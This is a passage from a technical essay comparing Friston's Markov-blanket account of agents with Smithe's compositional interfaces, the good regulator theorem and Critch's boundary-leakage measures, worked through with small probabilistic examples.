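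### The record of signals as a blanket

In the coin example, however, an observer with a record of every signal knows the previous value of $s$. That value determines both $\eta$ and $\mu$, so neither gives the observer any information about the other.

This holds for any two machines wired through an interface, provided that their starting states and their noise are independent. Let $p_E$ be the environment's update probabilities and $p_A$ the agent's, and let arrows denote whole histories. The probability of everything that happens up to step $T$ is

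$$\begin{aligned}
p(\vec\eta, \vec s, \vec a, \vec\mu) = {} & \Big[p(\eta_0, s_0)\prod_{t=0}^{T-1} p_E(\eta_{t+1}, s_{t+1} \mid \eta_t, s_t, a_t)\Big] \\
& \times \Big[p(\mu_0, a_0)\prod_{t=0}^{T-1} p_A(\mu_{t+1}, a_{t+1} \mid \mu_t, a_t, s_t)\Big]
\end{aligned}$$

Internal states do not appear in the first bracket, and external states do not appear in the second. Call the brackets $G(\vec\eta, \vec b)$ and $H(\vec\mu, \vec b)$, where $\vec b = (\vec s, \vec a)$ is the record of signals. The probability of the record is the sum of $G$ over all external histories times the sum of $H$ over all internal histories. Dividing by it gives

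$$p(\vec\eta, \vec\mu \mid \vec b) = \frac{G(\vec\eta, \vec b)}{\sum_{\vec\eta} G(\vec\eta, \vec b)} \times \frac{H(\vec\mu, \vec b)}{\sum_{\vec\mu} H(\vec\mu, \vec b)} = p(\vec\eta \mid \vec b)\, p(\vec\mu \mid \vec b)$$

so the two histories are independent given the record. If we add up the probabilities over all earlier values of $\eta$ and $\mu$, we get the same result for the present states: given the record up to now, the present inside and the present outside are independent. The proof needs no steady state and no restriction on circulation. It is the discrete counterpart of the path-based blanket that Friston's school now prefers.

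The two machines' starting states must be independent. Otherwise the machines could have something in common that no record of their signals would explain, such as a password that someone gave to both and neither ever transmits. Friston and colleagues avoid this problem by conditioning on the initial states as well as on the path of the blanket.

The noise must be independent for a similar reason. If one hidden coin toss updates both memories at each step, the machines gain a shared bit that no signal carries. Rosas and colleagues measure this connection as the information that the two halves' next states share, given both pasts. They argue that a system with a lot of it is poorly described as a loop of perception and action. Smithe's rule for putting two generative models side by side multiplies their update probabilities, so systems built separately and then wired together automatically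 have independent noise. A single machine on a joint interface, such as one that represents two rooms with an open door between them, might not have independent noise.

The record must also contain the signals that actually pass between the machines. *Expanding the Active Inference Landscape* points out that a robot can know its own action only if "action" means the signal sent to its motors. Suppose we record the robot's movement instead of its motor command. A slow movement could result from a weak command or a slippery floor, so learning that the command was strong makes a slippery floor more likely. Conditioning on the movement can therefore make the robot's memory and the floor dependent, just as conditioning on an occupied receptor made sugar and toxin dependent.

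In one sense, an interface generalises a Markov blanket. When a modeller wires two independent systems together through an interface, the complete record of the signals is a Markov blanket, in Pearl's sense, between their histories. The proof also works for polynomial interfaces, because the record shows the system's configuration at every step. A standard blanket, by contrast, has a fixed list of variables.

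*Possible Principles for Aligned Structure Learning Agents* (2024) defines the boundary as a blanket between whole processes. An interface between independent systems satisfies this definition but does not generally satisfy the blanket condition, which requires independence at a single moment.

Rosas and colleagues also show that the signals don't have to be declared. Their method starts with a division of a system into two halves. It groups together all the pasts of one half that lead to the same predictions about the other, and these groups are the signals between the halves. In the coin example, it finds that $s$ is the signal from the environment to the agent, and that there is no signal in the other direction because the agent's constant output affects nothing. But the method finds signals for every possible division, so it doesn't determine where to divide the system.

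### Inference has to be added by hand

The record of signals limits what an agent could know about its environment. Whether the agent comes anywhere near this limit depends on how it updates its beliefs. In Smithe's definition, the controller's update map has the type

$$\mathcal{D}S \times O \to \mathcal{D}S$$

where $\mathcal{D}S$ is the set of probability distributions over the states $S$. Smithe calls this the "type signature of Bayesian inversion", but, as we saw, even a map that ignores the observation has it.

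Before the thermometer showed cold, the heating agent assigned probabilities 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 to freezing, chilly and cosy. The table lists four ways, all of the right type, for the agent to take the reading into account before it predicts the effect of its next action.

| Rule for updating | Freezing | Chilly | Cosy | Divergence from the posterior (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use Bayes' rule | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0 | 0 |
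| Use Bayes' rule, then swap freezing and chilly | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.55 |
| Ignore the reading | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 | Infinite |
| Read cold as warm | 0 | 0 | 1 | Infinite |

The last two divergences are infinite because the agent still gives some probability to a cosy room after the reading has ruled it out. Neither the free energy lemma nor the type of the update map puts an upper limit on the divergence.

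A modeller could add the missing requirement to the definition. Let $u$ be the update map, $q$ the current belief, $o$ the observation and $\alpha$ the action that the controller selects. Let $P(x' \mid x, \alpha)$ be the generative model's probability of moving from state $x$ to state $x'$. An exactly Bayesian controller satisfies

$$u(q, o)(x') = \frac{\sum_{x:\, \vartheta_o(x) = o} q(x)\, P(x' \mid x, \alpha)}{\sum_{x:\, \vartheta_o(x) = o} q(x)}$$

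whenever $q$ gives the observation a positive probability. The sums include only the states whose reading is $o$. Active inference often relies on approximations, so a more practical requirement might limit the divergence between the two sides. Smithe's definition includes neither requirement. Even with the exact one, the controller would reason correctly only according to its own model.

*Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners* (2021) starts from a machine and defines when its states can be treated as beliefs. An interpretation map $\psi$ assigns each state of the machine a probability distribution over some hidden variable. The map counts as part of an interpretation only if it and a model of the hidden variable together satisfy a consistency equation. Roughly, updating the machine and then interpreting its new state must give the same belief as interpreting the old state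 and then applying Bayes' rule.

The agent in the coin example passes this test. Let $\psi(\mu)$ be the belief that $\eta$ certainly equals $\mu$. When the environment displays $s$, both memories change to $s$, so the interpretation remains correct.

Now suppose the agent's memory is stuck, so that $\mu' = \mu$. With the same model of the environment, no interpretation is possible, because the same memory state would have to represent certainty that $\eta = 0$ after one display and that $\eta = 1$ after another. But an interpretation is possible under a different model, in which the hidden variable never changes and the displays are unrelated to it, because irrelevant evidence should not change a reasoner's beliefs. The paper accepts that calling a machine a consistent reasoner always involves some choice of interpretation.

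The consistency equation is therefore a demanding test only if we fix the model first. Smithe's definition does this by making the generative model part of the agent. Adding a consistency requirement to it would therefore exclude controllers that ignore their readings. *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle* (2025) connects interpretation maps with a principle from control theory, which says roughly that a controller that reliably cancels a disturbance must contain a model of it. This connection might eventually justify attributing beliefs to a controller because of what it achieves, instead of because the modeller declared them.

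Friston's school defines a system's belief as the posterior, which guarantees that the belief is correct. But the system must then have enough internal states to encode the posterior, and Friston and colleagues say that the active states and the internal states must each outnumber the sensory states. Smithe's definition guarantees that the controller has a belief, but not that the belief is correct.

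His definition also ensures that the controller has enough internal states, because it defines them as all the distributions over $S$. A physical controller can't have that many, since there are infinitely many distributions over even a room's three states, and a chip with 8 bits of memory can distinguish only 256 of them.

### What happens when systems are joined

Smithe's rules give the interface of a combined system without any calculation of how that system behaves. No such rule exists for the blanket condition, because joining two systems can change their steady-state density.

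Suppose two coin tossers each have a recorder that stores the previous result displayed. At any moment, each recorder's memory is independent of everything outside it, because both coins now show new tosses and the other recorder stores results from a different coin. The blanket condition therefore holds for both recorders. Now suppose we connect the second recorder to the first coin instead of its own. The recorders keep the same interfaces and rules, and the new wiring is permitted. But both now store the same bit, which cannot be inferred from the current display, so the blanket condition fails for both.

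With continuous, noisy variables, the failure is only partial. Let a signal follow $\dot s = -s + \text{noise}$, and let two cells respond to it with

$$\dot\mu_1 = -\mu_1 + s + \text{noise}, \qquad \dot\mu_2 = -\mu_2 + s + \text{noise}$$

with $\Gamma$ equal to the identity. The covariance between the two cells is 1/2, of which the current signal accounts for half. The correlation that remains given $s$ is 0.2. If each cell had its own independent signal, it would be zero.

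Smithe mentions that one can calculate the fixed points of a combined system from the fixed points of its parts and the way they interact, a result he credits to Spivak. This is useful, but it does not give us the steady-state density. A fixed point is a state in which a system stays while its input is constant. If the second cell responds ten times more slowly, with

$$\dot\mu_2 = 0.1(-\mu_2 + s) + \text{noise}$$

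then, ignoring noise, both cells still have a fixed point at $\mu = s$ for any constant signal. But the correlation between them given the current signal drops from 0.2 to about 0.02. To check the blanket condition, we need to know how the parts respond to a changing signal, and we have to repeat the check whenever we change the wiring.

The independence of whole histories is much easier to preserve. If every part has its own independent noise and starting state, the probability of everything that happens is a product of one factor for the inside and one for the outside, however we group the parts. The record of signals between the two groups is therefore always a blanket between their histories. In the house with two heating agents and a manager, someone could replace the bedroom agent with another that has its own independent noise and starting state without having to check this independence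 again.

Bayesian inference does not combine as easily as interfaces do. Smithe's definition requires the controller for the whole house to hold a distribution over its 18 joint states, which takes 17 independent numbers. But his rule for joining controllers multiplies their state spaces, so the combined controller holds a separate distribution for each three-state room and one for the two-state manager, which takes only $2 + 2 + 1 = 5$ numbers.

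Separate distributions cannot represent correlations. Suppose one boiler heats both rooms and is equally likely to be working or broken, so either both rooms are cosy or both are freezing. The separate beliefs can give each room a probability of 1/2 of being cosy, but together they imply a probability of 1/2 that one room is cosy and the other is freezing, which cannot happen. Statisticians often accept this kind of approximation because it makes calculations much easier. But the agent for the whole house might not follow Bayes' rule exactly, even if the manager and both room agents do.

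## Does stipulating the interface give up explaining where agents come from?

Smithe's definitions apply only once somebody has declared the bacterium's inputs and outputs. A category theorist who had the equations of motion for every molecule in the sugar solution could not use the definitions to work out which molecules made up the bacterium. A critic could therefore say that the compositional approach avoids the objections to Friston's derivation by abandoning its aim. Friston wanted to explain which physical systems are agents and why there are any, and a language for describing agents explains neither.

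The language permits almost any boundary. Suppose a world has ten switches, and each switch's next position depends on the current positions of all ten. There are $2^{10} - 2 = 1{,}022$ ways to call some of the switches the agent and the rest its environment. In each case, we can let each side output the positions of all its switches and receive the positions of all the others. The two sides are then Moore machines that, wired together, reproduce the original world exactly. So being able to write a division with an interface is no evidence that the division is the right one.

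### Things by definition

The charge is less damaging if the Markov-blanket derivation didn't explain the boundary either. In the preprint of their reply to Biehl and colleagues, Friston and colleagues write that a thing is "defined stipulatively in terms of a Markov blanket", and they describe the steady state as a stipulation too. A few lines earlier, they claim that anything that exists actively seeks evidence for its own existence. That claim covers everything only because, by their definition, whatever lacks a blanket is not a thing. So if Friston was right in 2013 that a candle flame has no blanket, the flame is not a counterexample.

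Scientists and mathematicians often start from definitions like this. Euclid's theorems about triangles depend on a definition of a triangle, and that doesn't weaken them. But a biologist can't learn from the free energy lemma which groups of molecules have blankets, just as a surveyor can't learn from Euclid's theorems which fields are triangular.

Friston's 2013 simulation did not explain where agents come from, because he identified the Markov blanket from a list of contacts. The later path-based derivation assumes the division into groups. Two machines wired through an interface have the same kind of independence as those groups if their noise and starting states are independent. A modeller who stipulates an interface therefore gives up very little that Friston's school had established about the boundary itself.

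The modeller does give up a hypothesis. Friston proposed that local forces and persistence mark things off from their surroundings, and researchers can test that in simulations. Pearson tested it in 2026 by looking for blankets around simulated chemical spots that grow and divide. The result was discouraging, because empty patches had blankets too, but it did show something about the simulated chemistry. A modeller who declares an interface makes no comparable prediction.

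In practice, the two schools work more alike than this suggests. Friston and colleagues call the derivation by itself "just a theoretical exercise" and are more interested in writing down a generative model and building a system that follows it. The priors in that model then define the steady state, so the modeller has specified the agent.

### Inference as a game

Smithe still hopes to recover the free-energy principle inside the compositional framework, starting from statistical games, which he introduced in *Compositional Active Inference I* (2021).

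A game is built on a Bayesian lens, which has a forward part that predicts observations from hidden causes and a backward part that updates beliefs about those causes. The update depends on both the prior and the observation. In our first example, the chain of sugar, receptor and switch, the forward part predicts the receptor from the sugar. With the same probabilities as before, the exact backward part raises the probability of plentiful sugar from its prior of 0.75 to about 0.96 if the receptor is bound, and lowers it to 0.25 if it is not.

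Lenses can be joined end to end. Suppose the cell can observe only the chemical switch inside it. If the switch is on, the cell can first update its belief that the receptor is bound, from 0.70 to 0.903. It can then update its belief about sugar:

$$0.903 \times 0.964 + 0.097 \times 0.25 \approx 0.90$$

This is the answer Bayes' rule gives for the whole chain at once. Smithe proves that exact updates always combine this way, except for observations with probability zero.

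We turn a lens into a game by adding a score that depends on the context, meaning the prior and how the surroundings actually produce observations. In the games relevant here, the score is the average free energy, so lower is better.

| Rule for updating | Receptor behaves as predicted | Receptor always unbound |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes' rule | 0.61 | 1.20 |
| Ignore the receptor | 0.98 | 1.75 |

So far nothing moves. An approximate inference doctrine is a systematic recipe that turns each game into a dynamical system that plays it. One such recipe, the Laplace doctrine, applies to Gaussian models. In the simplest case the hidden cause has prior mean $m$ and variance $\sigma_x^2$, and the observation $y$ equals the cause plus noise of variance $\sigma_y^2$. The system stores an estimate $x$ and repeatedly replaces it with

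$$x + \lambda\left[\frac{y - x}{\sigma_y^2} - \frac{x - m}{\sigma_x^2}\right]$$

With $m = 0$, both variances equal to 1, $\lambda = 0.25$ and an observation of 2, the estimate goes from 0 to 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875, and settles at 1, the posterior mean. Smithe's doctoral thesis, *Mathematical Foundations for a Compositional Account of the Bayesian Brain* (2023), uses recipes of this kind to explain why cortical circuits seem to carry predictions in one direction and errors in the other. Because the recipes respect composition, a modeller can work out the dynamics for each level of a model and connect them, instead of deriving the whole circuit from scratch.

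An *active* inference doctrine does the same for games on a polynomial interface. For the eyes in our earlier example, which register three colours when open and light or dark when shut, a game predicts a distribution over all five combinations of configuration and input. The system acts by drawing a configuration from its predictions, so if it strongly expects its eyes to be open, it will usually open them. In *Polynomial Life*, Smithe uses this to model homeostasis. A system with a firm prior that its temperature is in the acceptable range will tend to move until its temperature is in that range. If the prior is completely certain, the system stops updating its beliefs, and its actions no longer depend on what is outside.

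### The conjectured adjoint

A doctrine goes from inference to physics, whereas the free-energy principle starts with a physical system and finds the inference that the system appears to perform. Smithe suggests that the best inferential description of a system should come from a left adjoint to some active inference doctrine.

Rounding up is a familiar left adjoint. Every integer is also a real number, and going back from real numbers to integers requires a choice. Rounding up makes that choice so that, for any real number $x$ and integer $n$,

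$$\lceil x \rceil \le n \quad\text{exactly when}\quad x \le n$$

In general, the inequalities become maps. Let $D$ be the doctrine, which turns a game $G$ into a system $D(G)$. A left adjoint $L$ turns each system $S$ into a game $L(S)$ so that maps between games correspond one-to-one with maps between systems:

$$L(S) \to G \quad\longleftrightarrow\quad S \to D(G)$$

The correspondence also has to be compatible with composing maps. A map between systems is a function between their states that respects how the states change. If we take $G$ to be $L(S)$, the correspondence gives a map from $S$ to the machine that plays $L(S)$. Every other map from $S$ to a game-playing machine then passes through this one in a unique way. This is the precise sense in which $L(S)$ would be the *best* description of $S$.

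But the best description may be a bad one. Rounding up turns both 2.001 and 2.999 into 3, but that doesn't show that every number is an integer. Similarly, an adjoint would not show that every system performs inference. It would assign a game even to the loop of sugar, receptor, chemistry and flagella, whose motion does not descend any free energy, but the machine that plays the game might move quite differently from the loop.

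The maps between games in *Polynomial Life* are also a problem, because Smithe requires them to preserve predictions but not update rules or scores. A cell that uses Bayes' rule and a cell that ignores its receptor can make the same predictions, in which case their games count as equivalent. An adjoint determines its result only up to equivalence, so it would settle what a system predicts but not whether the system learns from its observations. Smithe would need stricter maps to recover the whole inference claim.

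Even with better maps, the boundary would remain an input. For each interface, given by a polynomial $p$, the construction has a category of games on $p$, a category of systems on $p$, and a doctrine between them. The adjoint would take a system that already has the interface $p$ and return a game on the same $p$. If a modeller treats an arbitrary drop of sugar water as a system and lists what crosses its surface, the adjoint would assign the drop a game too. A proof would therefore support the inference claim but not the boundary claim.

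Smithe comes closer to the question of origins when he discusses autopoiesis, the process by which a living system produces and maintains itself. Such a system's prior would have to encode something like "maintain my morphology", which refers to the system itself, and he says it is not yet clear how best to write this down. His account of morphogenesis explains how components arrange themselves into a body by following chemical signals, but it starts with components that already have interfaces, priors and a pattern of signalling.

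The conjecture does not seem to have moved much since. In *Compositional Active Inference II*, St Clere Smithe calls the adjoint relation a hypothesis and leaves it to future work. In the last chapter of his thesis, he again presents it as an expectation, with the words "If this is true", and adds that the attempt might instead reveal what a successor to the free-energy principle would have to satisfy. He also describes the thesis's doctrines as "inherently perceptual", so he had yet to add action, and he lists the lack of *dynamical* generative models among the work's shortcomings. The conjecture therefore concerned an adjoint to something he had sketched but not fully worked out.

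A non-exhaustive search of preprint servers for later work found neither a proof nor a withdrawal. In *Structured Active Inference*, Smithe makes the generative model part of the definition of an agent. This gives every agent an inferential description from the start, but does not help with a system that comes without one.

### Beliefs from good regulation

Another way to get from physics to inference is to start with what a system achieves. In 1970 Roger Conant and Ross Ashby argued that anything able to keep a system under control has to model it, although their theorem covers only regulators that are not unnecessarily complex. In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) use a different definition of having a model to prove a result that covers all good regulators.

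The setup assumes from the start that the agent and the environment are separate machines. At each step, an agent in state $\mu$ performs an action $r(\mu)$. The environment moves from $\eta$ to $\eta'$ and returns a sensor reading $s$, and the agent moves to a new state $u(\mu, s)$. An observer picks a good set $G$ of pairs $(\mu, \eta)$ that count as success. The agent is a good regulator if there is a regulating set $R$, a non-empty subset of $G$ that the coupled system never leaves once inside.

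From $R$ we can read off a belief for each state of the agent:

$$\psi(\mu) = \{\eta : (\mu, \eta) \in R\}$$

These beliefs list the external states that the agent considers possible, without assigning them probabilities. Suppose the agent starts with the list $\psi(\mu)$, acts, and receives the reading $s$. Its new list must include every external state that could have followed. It may also include others, because Virgo and colleagues allow the agent to forget.

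They prove that the agent is a good regulator with the sets $G$ and $R$ if and only if its beliefs $\psi$ update consistently, at least one of its states has a non-empty belief, and every situation it considers possible is a good one.

For example, a thermostat might have two states, heating and idling, in a room that is freezing, chilly or cosy. Heating makes the room one step warmer if possible, and idling makes it one step colder. The thermometer then reports the new temperature as cold or warm, and the thermostat heats next if it is cold and idles if it is warm. The goal is that the room never freezes. If the thermostat is idling in a chilly room, the room freezes at the next step, so no regulating set can contain the pair (idling, chilly). That leaves two regulating sets that cover both of the thermostat's states.

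| State of the thermostat | Belief, from the larger set | Belief, from the smaller set |
|---|---|---|
| Heating | The room is chilly or cosy | The room is chilly |
| Idling | The room is cosy | The room is cosy |

Both interpretations are consistent, but they attribute different beliefs to the same device. Virgo and colleagues accept this. They think the beliefs belong partly to the observer, although the patterns in the dynamics that make an interpretation possible are real.

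The theorem needs no steady-state density, no blanket condition and no restriction on circulation. It also improves on the earlier result about the internal model principle, which assumed that the controller could observe everything it controlled. But it covers only deterministic systems in discrete time, and Virgo and colleagues say extending it to random systems is not straightforward. Their work grew partly out of an attempt to strip the technical assumptions from Friston's 2019 monograph, but they do not know whether their result is related to the free-energy principle in any precise way.

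It is also very easy to satisfy. A doorstop has one state and does nothing, but it counts as a good regulator if the door stays where it should. The single belief attributed to it never changes. Virgo and colleagues call such models trivial and contrast the doorstop with a detective, whose knowledge changes with each clue. They do not yet have a measure of how far a system is from the trivial case.

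The observer's choices matter most for this question. Virgo and colleagues list where to draw the agent's boundary, what to treat as its goal, and which regulating set to use. They suggest that the good set could contain all the states in which the system still exists, which would tie the goal to survival. A fact about the system could then replace the choice of goal, but the observer would still have to choose the boundary, since we have to know which system we mean before we can ask whether it still exists.

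### Measuring how far a boundary leaks

Instead of asking what a given boundary implies, we can ask how good a boundary it is. Andrew Critch does this in *«Boundaries», Part 3a*, a post on the forum LessWrong, where he defines the boundary of a living system as an "approximate directed Markov blanket". He divides the state of the world into an environment, a passive boundary, an active boundary and an interior that he calls the viscera. In the notation used here, these are $\eta$, $s$, $a$ and $\mu$. With a prime for the next step, the leaks in the two directions are

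$$\text{infiltration} = I\big((\mu', a');\, \eta \mid \mu, a, s\big), \qquad \text{exfiltration} = I\big((\eta', s');\, \mu \mid \eta, s, a\big)$$

averaged over time or combined in some other way. Infiltration is what the environment adds to a prediction of the system's next interior and active states, for someone who already knows the system's current state, including its passive boundary. Exfiltration is the reverse.

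In an invented example, the sugar outside a cell and the state of its receptor are independent fair coin tosses. The chemistry inside usually copies the receptor, but sometimes sugar seeps through the membrane and sets the chemistry directly.

| Probability that sugar bypasses the receptor | Infiltration (nats) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.036 |
| 0.5 | 0.216 |
| 1 | 0.693 |

Unlike a bare interface, this gives a modeller a number for how much a declared list of inputs leaves out of what actually gets in. When both leaks are zero, the system satisfies the coupling condition in discrete time, but it may not satisfy the blanket condition. The coin-copying agent, for example, shared a whole bit with its environment but has no leak in either direction. The measures also don't detect a hidden coin toss that updates both sides at once, because neither side's past then helps to predict the other's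 future.

A low leak alone can't pick out the agent, because counting the entire world as the interior leaves no environment to leak from. Critch therefore adds that the interior and boundary must together carry out a decision-making process that maintains the whole arrangement. He represents this process as a rule that predicts the system's next interior and active states from its current state. The rule must keep predicting well, so a cell that swims into acid and dissolves stops meeting the definition.

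Critch runs into the same difficulty here as Smithe, because any function of the right type counts as a decision rule. Heat reaches the inside of a pebble only through its surface, so a rule that calculates the pebble's next temperature from its surface and interior would predict it well for centuries. The pebble therefore seems to qualify. Critch argues that self-preserving systems should be common because those whose decisions keep them going last longer, which he calls the "survival of the survivalists". This is a sensible reason to expect many agents once some exist, but it does not explain how the first one formed.

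Critch differs from Friston's school mainly over what living systems do inside their boundaries. He thinks that many organisms settle for good enough instead of minimising anything, and that they persist by continuing to function as decision-makers, not by minimising surprise. But he too assumes a fixed division of the world into four parts. One commenter on the post asks how the definition would handle a baby that grows inside its mother and only gradually acquires its own boundaries. Calculating the leaks separately for each moment might record this change as values that start high and then fall, but somebody would still have to specify in advance which variables will become the baby.

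### From wholes to parts

Category theorists have noticed the gap. The Topos Institute's *Ontological Commitments for Boundaries* describes a workshop where Nathaniel Virgo gave a talk on the good regulator theorem. A small group then listed all the words and symbols he had used, and found that each member had been translating even basic terms such as "system" into different mathematics. They proposed a common vocabulary based on Myers's systems theory, in which an interface is a type, a system is an object that belongs to a type, and an interaction is a way of wiring types together.

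Their list of ideas that still need definitions includes "part of the system" and a division of the state space that does not follow the dynamics. Finding the bacterium in the sugar solution requires both. In the proposed vocabulary, nobody can refer to a system without giving its interface, so a description of the solution can't include the bacterium until someone has written down its type.

David Corfield's outline for a Topos Institute seminar in March 2026 cites Smithe's *Structured Active Inference* and the regulator theorem together, as attempts to understand autonomous systems as an agent and a controller with dual interfaces. Both start with the two halves already separate, but they put the division in different places. Smithe's controller is connected to the agent's own generative model, whereas the theorem's regulator is connected to its environment.

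Composition builds a whole from parts. To find agents, we would need to do the reverse, starting with a closed system $S$ and finding interfaces $p$ and $q$, a system on each, and a wiring that together give back $S$. Virgo and colleagues think category theory would suit a study of every possible division at once. Listing the divisions isn't enough to find agents, since all 1,022 divisions of the world of ten switches work.

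Ranking the divisions might help. Suppose the switches form two groups of five, and each switch depends only on its own group, except for one link from each group to the other. The division between the groups then needs one binary signal each way, while most other divisions need more. But separating a single switch from the rest also requires little signalling. The switch has two possible outputs, and its input only has to specify its next position from each of its two current positions, which takes at most four values. Counting signals would therefore favour the groups of five over most alternatives, but it would give a group and one of its own switches almost the same score.
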